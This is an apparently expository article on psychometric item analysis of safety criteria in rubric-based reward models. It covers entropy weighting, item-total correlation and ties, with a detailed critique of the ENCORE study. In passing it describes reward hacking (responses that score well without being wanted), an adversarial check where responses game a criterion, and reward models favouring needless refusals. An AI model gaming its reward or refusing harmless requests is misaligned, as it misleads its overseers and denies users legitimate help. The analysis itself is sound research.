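# Psychometric item analysis of safety criteria in rubric-based reward models

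## Safety criteria, judges and the table of verdicts

In educational testing, item analysis studies an exam one question at a time. The examiner looks at which questions the stronger candidates got right and the weaker ones got wrong, which questions everyone got right, and which ones a group of candidates got wrong for reasons unrelated to the subject. Developers of AI systems now face a similar task. Many of them train chatbots against a list of written requirements, such as "does not reveal personal data", and have a second AI system mark every answer against the list. The marks add up to a score, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. A requirement that fails to separate good answers from bad ones wastes effort and may teach the chatbot the wrong thing.

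### From a single score to a rubric

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to make its answers useful and safe. The standard method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model stands in for the human raters because they cannot read every answer produced during training.

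An ordinary reward model returns a single number without showing what contributed to it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a score based 40% on helpfulness and 60% on length. A developer who could see that breakdown would know that the model rewards padding. Without the breakdown, the chatbot learns to write too much, which is a form of *reward hacking*, where answers score highly without being what people want.

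A *rubric-based reward model* breaks the number into parts. The rubric, a device that *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, traces to school assessment, is a list of criteria, each of them one written requirement. A judge, usually another language model, reads the response and gives a verdict on each criterion: 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail. The reward is the weighted share of criteria passed:

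$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j G_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $G_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps $R$ between 0 and 1, so scores from long and short rubrics are comparable. Verdicts can be pass/fail or marks on a scale. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains AI research assistants, the judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4, and the same formula combines the rescaled marks.

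Each criterion's weight reflects someone's judgment of its importance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave "Essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "Important" ones 0.7, "Optional" ones 0.3 and "Pitfall" ones 0.9. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that such weights set how much a criterion should count but don't measure how well its verdict distinguishes between the current responses. Item analysis examines how well verdicts make that distinction.

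Gunjal and colleagues worded their pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a pass is always good. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives undesirable features negative weights and awards credit when they are absent. An analyst has to reverse the coding of those columns before any analysis, or a good criterion will seem to discriminate in the wrong direction.

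Rubrics also differ in whether their criteria are written for one prompt or reused across many. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for every prompt, and found that a fixed generic list did worse because it missed what each prompt required. Safety researchers often reuse rules anyway. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, applied the same ten safety rules, including "The response should not stereotype based on race, gender, or sexual orientation," to about 70,000 pairs of responses. A reused rule can be irrelevant to the conversation being judged, and *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of a rule about animal protection and a conversation about cybercrime. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, combines the two approaches by filling reusable templates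 with the details of each scenario.

Verdicts can come from separate judge calls, one per criterion, or from a single call in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a list, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The single call uses less compute, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that batching lowers accuracy. A *multi-head reward model*, a neural network with a separate output, or head, for each criterion, needs no judge after training. Li and colleagues had a large model rate every response on the ten rules, then trained a smaller one to reproduce the ratings and added a layer of fixed weights on top. Wang and colleagues used 19 heads and let the weights depend on the prompt, so that safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem. Such models predict ratings, so their scores contain the network's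 own errors as well as the original rater's.

Two popular arrangements produce no verdicts on individual criteria. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way. In the other arrangement, a system reads a rubric and picks the better of two responses. Some papers, including *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), use "rubric-based reward model" for this kind of system. In both cases, the analyst would have to go back and collect a verdict for each response on each criterion.

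### How written rules entered safety training

Safety training used written rules before most people called them rubrics. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022) described Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 23 rules such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Human raters judged one rule at a time. Three months later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced the human raters of harmfulness with a language model, which compared two answers under a principle from a short "constitution". They trained an ordinary preference model on these comparisons, so it gave one overall score rather than a score for each principle. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI scored the rules separately before combining them. A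 grader model estimated the probability that simple propositions were true, for instance that a refusal contains a short apology, and a fitted linear formula turned these probabilities into extra reward during training. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

By 2026 rubric rewards are in common use. Two surveys appeared in August alone, *The Rules of the Game* and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), and *Rubricon* (2026) trains a nine-billion-parameter model on automatically written rubrics, then grades it against rubrics written by experts. Writing rubrics automatically is still the weak point. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 hard comparisons, 7% of them about safety, and found that judges were 27 points more accurate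 with human-written criteria than with model-written ones. The judges had the same set-up in both conditions, so the gap came from the criteria.

### The table of verdicts

Every statistic in item analysis comes from the same table, which has one row per response and one column per criterion. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a former colleague's home address, and the chatbot drafts four responses. The weights are in brackets.

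| Response | Reveals no personal data (1.0) | Contains no threats (1.0) | Does not lecture the user (0.7) | Suggests a lawful alternative (0.3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines, suggests asking a mutual friend | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B: declines with a sermon on privacy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C: declines in one polite line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| D: gives the address, also suggests a mutual friend | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
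| Pass rate | 75% | 100% | 75% | 50% | |

The weighted sum of the verdicts in each row is that response's reward. Responses B and D tie at 0.67, although B only preaches and D gives out the address. Yazdani and colleagues object to the weighted sum because different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward, and training then treats the responses as equally good.

Each column of the table contains the verdicts on one criterion, which are the data for item analysis. All four responses pass the criterion on threats, so it did not help rank them. Deleting it for that reason would be a mistake, since the next response might contain a threat. The table alone shows whether the verdicts on a criterion vary, but not whether the criterion measures quality or belongs in the rubric.

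Grading with a rubric is closely parallel to a school test. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) compares the response to the examinee, the rubric to the test, and the judge to the scorer. Each criterion is then a question. The parallel is weaker for the scorer, because judges make a fair number of mistakes. Mu and colleagues checked their graders against labels they had assigned by hand and measured accuracies from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.76. A 0 in the table may therefore reflect a bad response or a bad verdict. The parallel is also weaker for the examinees, because Yazdani and colleagues drew eight responses to each prompt from the same model, which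 is more like eight attempts by one pupil than a class of eight.

The word "item" hides large differences in what studies put in their rows. Yazdani and colleagues compare responses to one prompt. Li and colleagues pool responses to tens of thousands of prompts. Zhu's rows are short science answers built to contain known facts. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) put 192 language models in the rows and 5,255 benchmark prompts in the columns. Part of their analysis uses a smaller table of 134 models by eight benchmarks, where each cell is an estimated ability.

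Results from one kind of table may not hold in another. For example, a prompt separates models well if cautious models refuse it and permissive ones comply, but the matching criterion might never fail among eight responses from a single cautious model. Tables also differ in size. Ten reused rules give one very long table whose columns keep the same wording throughout, whereas prompt-specific criteria give thousands of tiny tables, and any statistic based on eight rows will be unreliable.

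### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Nothing in the table identifies the responses that people would actually call good. For that, many studies turn to *preference pairs*: one prompt, two responses and a label for the one a human preferred. Li and colleagues took theirs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two widely used collections of safety comparisons. The usual link between scores and choices is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives response $y_A$ to prompt $x$ the score $r(x, y_A)$, the probability that a person prefers $y_A$ to $y_B$ is

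$$P(y_A \succ y_B) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

The same formula can fit a rubric's weights if $r$ is replaced with a weighted sum of verdicts. If both responses in a pair get the same verdict on a criterion, that criterion cancels out of the difference, and the pair carries no information about the criterion's weight. This will happen often with pass/fail safety criteria, because in most pairs neither response will contain a threat.

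Ties also affect *preference accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a criterion scores the preferred response above the rejected one. In Li and colleagues' formula, a tie counts as a miss, so a criterion that every response passes would get 0%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

Preference labels don't record how much better one answer is than the other. Wang and colleagues note that a pair with ratings of 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair with ratings of 2 and 3. Raters can also reward the wrong thing. Mu and colleagues found that some of their raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help a user in another country.

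### What it means for a criterion to carry signal

Authors describe criteria as "informative", "discriminative" or carrying signal, but they don't always mean the same thing. The weakest version of the claim is that the verdicts vary. *Score entropy* measures this variation as how evenly the verdicts spread over the possible scores. Variation is easy to produce, though, since verdicts chosen by coin toss would also vary a lot.

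A stronger claim is that a criterion's verdicts agree with those of the other criteria. *Item-total correlation* measures whether responses that pass one criterion also do well on the rest, and *discrimination*, from item response theory, describes how sharply the chance of passing rises with a response's underlying quality. In the invented table, the criterion on personal data agrees poorly with the others, since the one response that fails it passes everything else. Four made-up rows prove nothing, but a response that leaks personal data while being friendly and helpful is realistic. Agreement with the rest of a rubric is good only if the rest measures what matters.

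Agreement with human preference provides evidence from outside the rubric, but it depends heavily on which pairs of responses are compared. In many of the comparisons Zhang and colleagues selected, the rejected response was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Conventional reward models scored between 44% and 50% on the full set. A criterion that unintentionally measures polish could agree closely with human preference on easier pairs but not on these.

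A criterion may also mean different things for different groups of responses. A test for *differential item functioning* checks whether two groups pass a criterion at different rates even though their responses are equally good. Responses in different languages are an obvious case to test. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) estimates how much less or more safe each family of models is in other languages than in English. Some of any such gap may come from the models and some from particular prompts that work differently in translation, and a raw pass rate does not separate the two.

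Finally, signal can mean repeatability, or whether the verdict stays the same on a second run, with a reworded instruction or with a different judge. A single table cannot show this. Zhu argues that with one judge and one prompt, the judge's errors look like real differences between responses or between criteria, and no calculation on the same table can separate the two. Separating them requires gold labels (verdicts known to be correct) or several wordings of the instruction.

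*PReMISE* (2026) applies several of these checks separately when evaluating rubrics and adds an adversarial check, in which an attacker writes a response meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. A criterion's verdicts could vary, agree with those of neighbouring criteria and match human choices, yet the criterion could still fail the adversarial check because no response in the table had attempted such an attack.

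## The entropy of a rule's scores

Variation is the cheapest property to check, because it needs no gold labels and no second criterion. The usual measure is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication. If a share $p(s)$ of responses gets the score $s$ on a criterion, the entropy of the scores is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\ln p(s)$$

Entropy is zero when every response gets the same score, and highest when the scores are spread evenly over the possible values. For a pass/fail criterion, the maximum is ln 2, about 0.693, at a pass rate of 50%. At a pass rate of 95%, entropy is only 0.199. If a judge scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are eleven possible scores, and the maximum rises to ln 11, about 2.40. Entropy does not depend on the distance between scores, so a criterion that splits responses evenly between 0.8 and 0.9 has the same entropy as one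 that splits them evenly between 0 and 1.

The main study of entropy in safety rubrics concluded that more entropy is worse. A school examiner would expect the opposite, at least up to a point, because a question that everyone answers correctly doesn't distinguish between students.

### A strong correlation across ten rules

In *ENCORE*, the published version of their ten-rule study, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 100 safety rules and had GPT-4 pick the ten most critical and representative. They used Llama3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to score every response from 0 to 1 under each rule, then computed each rule's preference accuracy and the entropy of its scores over the whole dataset.

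The rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was -0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and -0.93 on the two datasets combined. For HH-RLHF, the paper's figure gives -0.84, while a table in the longer 2025 version gives -0.87. In the longer version, the correlation was -0.89 in a check with 20 rules, and the result was weaker with differential entropy, the equivalent of entropy for continuous scores. The pattern also appeared when a smaller judge, Llama3-8B-Instruct, rated 170,000 HH-RLHF samples.

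Li and colleagues explain this by comparing high-entropy scores to random guessing. Guessing would spread the scores evenly, so a rule with evenly spread scores probably fails to tell better responses from worse ones. They add that human annotators seem decisive, and that low-entropy rules resemble them.

Their method turns the observation into weights. The weight of rule $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

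where $H_k$ is the entropy of the rule's scores and $\tau$, set to 2, controls how harsh the penalty is. A very large $\tau$ makes all weights equal, and a very small one gives nearly everything to the rule with the lowest entropy. At $\tau = 2$ the penalty is mild. On an eleven-step scale, a rule with no variation at all gets only 3.3 times the weight of a rule with perfectly even scores. The calculation takes almost no computing time and uses no preference labels, which is much of its appeal.

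### Where the gain comes from

The test of the weights used the safety part of RewardBench, a public benchmark in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. It has 740 comparisons in five subsets. Every serious weighting scheme scored 97% or more on three of them. The other two reward opposite behavior. The better response refuses in Do Not Answer, where the prompts are harmful, and helps in XSTest Should Respond, where the prompts only sound harmful.

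| Weights on the ten rules | Do Not Answer (136 pairs) | XSTest Should Respond (250 pairs) | All safety (740 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.6 | 65.3 | 84.2 |
| Uniform | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Learned gate | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Entropy | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

The learned gate, which follows Wang and colleagues, is a small neural network that sets the weights for each prompt. Entropy weights scored 2.5 points higher than the gate and 3.0 points higher than uniform weights. The lead over uniform weights is about 22 pairs out of 740, and 17 of those 22 are in Do Not Answer. The gate did slightly better than entropy weights on the harmless prompts.

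With a different starting model, FsfairX-Llama3-8B, the gain was mainly on XSTest Should Respond, which rose from 42 to 68.8, while Do Not Answer rose only from 84.5 to 90.4. Entropy weights therefore mainly improved the scoring of refusals to harmful requests on the first model, but on the second they mainly reduced how often the reward model preferred needless refusals. It is hard to explain both results with one mechanism. The reported totals for the second model are 83.1 with entropy weights and 77.7 with uniform weights, but averaging the subset scores by size gives 87.3 and 76.7. Entropy weights score higher in both cases, though uniform weights were a weak baseline here, since random weights reached 80.6.

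Li and colleagues also tried keeping only the five rules with the lowest entropy and averaging their scores. This did better than picking rules at random but worse than weighting all ten.

### The theorem and its assumption

To justify the penalty, the paper offers a theorem about what would happen if training fitted the weights to human preferences with the Bradley-Terry model. According to the theorem, if the weights started at or near zero, the weight of a "maximally entropic" rule would stay near zero.

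Let $d_{ik}$ be the score of the first response in pair $i$ under rule $k$, minus the score of the second. Let $z_i$ be +1 if people preferred the first response and -1 if they preferred the second. The combined reward gap for the pair is $G_i = \sum_k w_k d_{ik}$, and the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-z_i G_i})$. Training moves each weight against the slope of the total loss, which is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = -\sum_i z_i\, d_{ik}\, \sigma(-z_i G_i)$$

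When all weights are zero, every $\sigma$ term equals one half. The first step in $w_k$ then depends only on $\sum_i z_i d_{ik}$, the total margin by which rule $k$ scores preferred responses above rejected ones. If that margin is close to zero, the first step hardly changes the weight.

Entropy does not appear in this expression. The theorem's wording introduces it by explaining "maximally entropic" as meaning that the rule "does not rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones". Those are different properties, and the proof needs only the second. The proof shows that training ignores rules unrelated to the preference label, but it doesn't follow that high-entropy rules are unrelated to the label.

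Suppose a pass/fail rule passes every preferred response and fails every rejected one. Half of all responses then pass, so the rule has the highest entropy a pass/fail rule can have. But $z_i d_{ik} = 1$ in every pair, so training raises its weight as fast as it can raise any weight. If every response passes a rule, the rule's entropy is zero and its score cancels out of every pair. Training never changes its weight, but the entropy formula gives it the largest weight in the rubric.

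The published version follows the theorem with a remark that the effect extends to any rule with a large noisy component, and that entropy is therefore "a smooth proxy for informativeness". However, both noise and real differences between good and bad responses raise entropy.

### Entropy as a ceiling on information

Information theory has a quantity that does measure how much a score reveals about a label. Let $Y$ record whether a response was the preferred or the rejected one in its pair. The *mutual information* between the scores and the label is

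$$I(S;Y) = H(S) - H(S \mid Y)$$

The last term is the entropy that remains among responses with the same label, averaged over the two labels. Because this term cannot be negative, the mutual information cannot exceed $H(S)$. The entropy of a rule's scores therefore limits how much they can reveal about human preference, though they may reveal far less.

Four invented pass/fail rules show how much the two quantities can differ. The last column gives each rule's weight, $e^{-H/2}$, before dividing by the total.

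| Rule | Preferred responses that pass | Rejected responses that pass | $H(S)$ | $I(S;Y)$ | Raw weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every response passes | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Splits every pair correctly | 100% | 0% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.71 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Catches a rare violation | 100% | 90% | 0.199 | 0.036 | 0.91 |

The perfect rule and the coin-toss rule get the same weight. In a rubric with only the constant rule and the perfect rule, the constant rule gets 0.586 of the weight and the perfect rule gets 0.414. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.5 changes the split to 0.8 and 0.2.

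This does limited harm as long as the constant rule stays constant. The rule adds 0.586 to the scores of both responses in every pair, so the preferred response still wins, but by 0.414 instead of 1. Benchmarks that check only which response scored higher, such as RewardBench, cannot detect the error. It might affect reinforcement learning, because the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model, and a smaller reward gap gives that penalty more relative weight. Algorithms that rescale rewards within each group of responses would undo the shrinkage.

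This weighting causes problems when a rule is nearly constant. Suppose every response satisfies the rule, but the judge wrongly fails 1% of them. The entropy of the rule's scores is then 0.056, and the rule gets 0.58 of the weight when paired with the perfect rule. Whenever the judge wrongly fails a preferred response, that response loses 0.58 on the near-constant rule and gains only 0.42 on the perfect one, so the rejected response scores higher. With equal weights, the two would tie.

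The same arithmetic can also help a developer. The rule in the bottom row might be the ban on threats, which one rejected response in ten breaks. It carries little information about the average pair, but a developer may well want it to dominate when it applies. Measures that favour spread would lower its weight. One such measure is item information, from item response theory, which peaks at a 50% chance of passing, as pass/fail entropy does. Penalising entropy therefore makes some sense for safety rules because rare failures can be serious, although the formula doesn't take seriousness into account.

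The ten-rule study offers no evidence about constant rules, because none of its rules can have been constant. A constant rule would have had the lowest entropy and an accuracy of 0%, or 50% if ties counted as half correct, which would have disrupted the correlation.

### Why graded scores may behave differently

The perfect pass/fail rule refutes the theorem as a general statement. It doesn't refute the correlation, which came from scores on a scale.

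There is a better argument for distrusting high entropy when the judge scores on a scale. The label $Y$ has only two values, so its mutual information with the scores cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.7 nats), however fine the scale. If a rule's scores have an entropy of 1.8 nats, at least 1.1 nats must come from variation among responses with the same label, which has nothing to do with which response people preferred.

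Scatter of that kind doesn't necessarily hurt accuracy. For example, three pairs might have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and 0.3 and 0.2, with the preferred response first. All six scores differ, so the entropy is as high as six responses allow, yet the rule gets every pair right. The scatter arises because some prompts draw worse answers than others, which doesn't affect comparisons within a pair. Entropy pooled over 70,000 pairs mixes this harmless variation with variation that reduces accuracy.

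The harmful kind of entropy is judge noise. Under a clear rule, Llama3-70B plausibly gives almost every response 1.0 and scores plain violations much lower. Under a vague rule, its scores may vary between 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 without much reason. Entropy would then measure the judge's inconsistency, and inconsistent scores would be less accurate. The correlation would reflect how one model uses the scale as much as it reflects the rules.

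Repeated judgments could test the story. *RAR^2* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and several universities, writes $q$ for the probability that the judge passes a given response and splits the variance of a pass/fail verdict $v$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

$\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is the part of the score variance that comes from stable differences between responses, and the rest is noise in the judge. If half the responses always pass one criterion and half always fail it, while the judge decides another criterion at random with even odds, both criteria have a pass rate of 50%, a variance of 0.25 and an entropy of 0.693 nats. Judging the same responses again distinguishes the two, because only the second criterion's verdicts will change.

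This confusion is common in practice. In *RAR^2*, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the signals during training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The paper's method drops criteria whose differences between responses look like judge noise. With a four-billion-parameter model, it scored 33.7 on average, compared with 32.1 for POW3R, which favours criteria that vary across the current responses. With a larger model, it scored 47.5, compared with 45.6 for POW3R. The tasks were medical and professional, so these results apply to safety rules only by analogy.

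Entropy weights might also help for a reason unrelated to reliability. In an equally weighted sum, a criterion with widely spread scores moves the total more than one whose scores bunch together, and penalising entropy would tend to even this out. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the difference between its average score for responses that satisfy it and its average for responses that don't, and shows that the criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by this gain.

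They then used gold labels to give every criterion the same gain, and the rankings got worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain magnifies their noise. Balancing the criteria therefore probably doesn't explain why entropy weights work, unless a mild adjustment helps even though a full one hurts.

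### Ties and the number of rules

When a rule's scores have low entropy $H$, many pairs of responses tie. Two responses picked at random get the same score with probability at least $e^{-H}$, which is 61% at an entropy of 0.5. How ties are handled can therefore determine which rules look accurate.

Suppose rule A ties in 90 pairs out of 100 and gets 9 of the other 10 right, while rule B ties in 10 pairs and gets 59 of the other 90 right. If ties count as misses, A scores 9% and B 59%. If each tie earns half a point, A scores 54% and B 64%. If ties are excluded, A scores 90% and B 66%, so A, the low-entropy rule, looks better.

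Li and colleagues define accuracy for the combined reward, which seldom ties, and their formula counts ties as misses. If they applied the same formula to single rules, the low-entropy rules did well even though their frequent ties counted against them, and the correlation is more impressive than it looks. If they left ties out, some of the correlation comes from scoring low-entropy rules only on the few clear-cut pairs. Reporting each rule's tie rate next to its accuracy would settle the question.

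Coarser scores make ties a bigger problem. When Fan and colleagues turned their judge's graded scores into pass/fail verdicts, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 31.4%. They attribute many ties to this kind of thresholding. The entropy pattern may not carry over when a developer moves from graded to pass/fail criteria.

The correlation is also based on only ten rules, though seventy thousand pairs fix each rule's position on the graph very precisely. With ten points, the standard 95% interval runs from -0.99 to -0.84 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from -0.96 to -0.45 on HH-RLHF. Even these intervals treat the rules as a random sample, but GPT-4 chose them for being critical and representative. The two datasets are not separate tests either, since the same judge scored both using the same ten rules. The 20-rule check helps, but a convincing replication would need new rules,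 a judge from another model family and some rules that almost every response passes, and none seems to have appeared.

A rule's accuracy also depends partly on the dataset. A LessWrong post, *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, examined ArmoRM, the 19-head reward model that Wang and colleagues built. Only one of the 19 heads predicted human choices better than chance on HH-RLHF, but 17 or 18 of the same heads did on RewardBench and another structured dataset. A rule that looks unreliable on one dataset may therefore do well on another, and weights computed from the first would still reflect its poor result there.

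### Opposite uses of spread

Xiaomin Li, lead author of the entropy study, had earlier worked on a method that seems to conflict with it. For each pair of responses, *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* picks the five rules, out of 100, on which the two responses' scores differ most, with a bonus for rules whose wording resembles the prompt. It would rank the rule that splits every pair correctly near the top and the rule that everything passes near the bottom.

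That paper also includes a theorem that choosing rules by the size of the gap maximises the mutual information between the labels those rules imply and the true preference. This can hold only if a larger gap means a more trustworthy label. A rule scored by coin toss produces the largest possible gap in half of all pairs, but its scores carry no information. Like the entropy theorem, this one depends on an assumption about the judge that can be checked only against outside labels.

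The resulting reward model ranked first for safety on RewardBench in January 2025. The two methods treat spread very differently, yet both did well on this benchmark, so a good score on it is poor evidence for either theory of spread. The methods are compatible in one important case. Both would favour a ban on threats, because its scores have low entropy over the whole dataset and differ widely between responses in the few pairs where one makes a threat. Li and colleagues suggest adding an entropy penalty to the earlier method's selection rule.

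*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead measures entropy across different readings of a rule, borrowing from the way courts read laws. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct applied 56 rules to 1,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, using twelve strategies for interpreting a rule, and the paper calculates how much the verdicts on each scenario varied. High entropy means that the same case gets different verdicts under different readings because the rule is ambiguous. The remedy is to rewrite the rule, and the paper trains a model to do so, with an optional reward for staying close to the original wording. A clear rule that half of all responses break would have low entropy on this measure and high entropy on Li's.

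"Entropy weights" can also mean the opposite of a penalty on score entropy. In a method common in decision analysis, the analyst divides each response's score on a criterion by the total across all responses, then takes the entropy of the resulting shares. If eight responses all score the same, each has a share of one eighth, so the entropy is at its maximum and the criterion gets no weight. Under the ENCORE formula, the same scores have an entropy of zero because only one value occurs, so the criterion gets the highest weight available.

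In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an entropy variant, apparently of the decision-analysis kind, since it uses each criterion's "normalized win-rate distributions". A judge compared eight responses to each prompt in pairs, one criterion at a time, with a tie counting as half a win. They then trained Qwen3-8B with different ways of weighting the criteria. Preset importance weights alone averaged 60.2 over four benchmarks of open-ended tasks, and the entropy variant averaged 61.5. The best result, 63.0, came from weights that multiply the spread of a criterion's win rates by a measure of how little it correlates with the other criteria. In that scheme, a constant criterion has no effect on the reward, whatever its preset weight. This is because the reward depends on how far each response lies from the best and worst results in its group, which are the same on a constant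 criterion.

Shen and colleagues attribute the entropy variant's lower score to its sensitivity to judge noise and extreme responses, and to the fact that it does not account for overlap between criteria. They treat a criterion that correlates with other criteria as partly redundant and rate it lower, whereas test designers have traditionally taken the same correlation as a sign that a question works.

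## Item-total correlation

Classical test theory treats every observed score as the sum of a true score and random error. Errors on different questions partly cancel when an examiner adds up the marks, so the total is a better guide to ability than any single mark. Test designers therefore prefer questions that correlate with the rest of the test. If strong students tend to get a question right and weak students tend to get it wrong, it probably tests the same ability as the others.

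The item-total correlation measures this tendency. For criterion $j$, it is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the verdicts $X_j$ and the total over all the other criteria:

$$r_j = \mathrm{corr}\Big(X_j,\ \sum_{k \neq j} X_k\Big)$$

Some papers call the item-total correlation "discrimination", as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) does for exam questions. Discrimination in item response theory is a different number, which comes from a fitted model.

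### Leaving a criterion out of its own total

The sum leaves out criterion $j$ because any criterion correlates perfectly with itself. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), which describes a test of how well students understand flight, explains that this is all "corrected" means in the phrase "corrected item-total correlation". If $T$ is the full total, with criterion $j$ included, then

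$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, T) = \mathrm{Var}(X_j) + \sum_{k \neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k)$$

The first term is positive whenever the verdicts vary, even if the criterion is unrelated to the others. In a rubric of $K$ unrelated criteria with equal variances, each criterion has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the full total. With ten criteria, that is 0.32, above the usual cut-off of 0.30, so ten criteria scored at random would all look acceptable.

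The four invented responses to the request for a former colleague's address show how much the correction can matter. Responses A, B and C keep the address private and pass 3, 1 and 2 of the other three criteria, an average of 2. Response D gives out the address and passes all three.

| Criterion | Correlation with full total | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals no personal data | 0.00 | -0.52 |
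| Contains no threats | undefined | undefined |
| Does not lecture the user | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Suggests a lawful alternative | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The privacy criterion's correlation with the full total is near zero, but its corrected correlation, which leaves the criterion out of the total, is clearly negative. The criterion on suggesting an alternative correlates positively with the full total only because the total includes it. The correlation for the criterion on threats is undefined because every response passes, which makes the standard deviation zero.

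Published figures don't always include the correction. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), Llama 3 judged summaries of Java code on five criteria. Four had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the overall ranking, and the fifth, conciseness, had 0.40. The overall ranking apparently includes the criterion being correlated with it. If all five criteria count equally, these figures are consistent with corrected values of roughly 0.8 for the four and 0.16 for conciseness, which would move conciseness from acceptable to poor.

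### Cut-offs and negative values

The usual cut-offs come from tests and questionnaires for people. The 2025 guidelines *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* treat a corrected value below 0.30 as a possible reason to remove an item. *Methods for Estimating Item-Score Reliability* cites a minimum of 0.3 to 0.4 for tests on which people try to do their best. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) calls values of 0.4 or more excellent, 0.3 to 0.4 good and 0.2 to 0.3 marginal, and credits the method to a 1991 textbook by Ebel and Frisbie.

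These cutoffs are conventions, and a good criterion can fall below them. In Zhu's science answers, each response contained a random selection of the ten facts on its checklist, and the error-free verdicts on different facts had an average correlation of 0.098. If the ten columns vary equally, the corrected item-total correlation is about 0.22, so the typical criterion would fall below 0.30 even though every verdict on it was right. When the responses in a table differ little in overall quality, these correlations will be lower however accurate the judge is, and so will KR-20, a reliability index for the whole table.

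The bands are even less meaningful when the table is small. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* applied them to 30 test scenarios, using seven language models as the rows, and found item-total correlations of 0.4 or above for 23 of them. So many high values suggest that the scenarios rank the models in much the same order. But with seven rows, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about -0.51 to 0.89, so the label on any one scenario is close to worthless.

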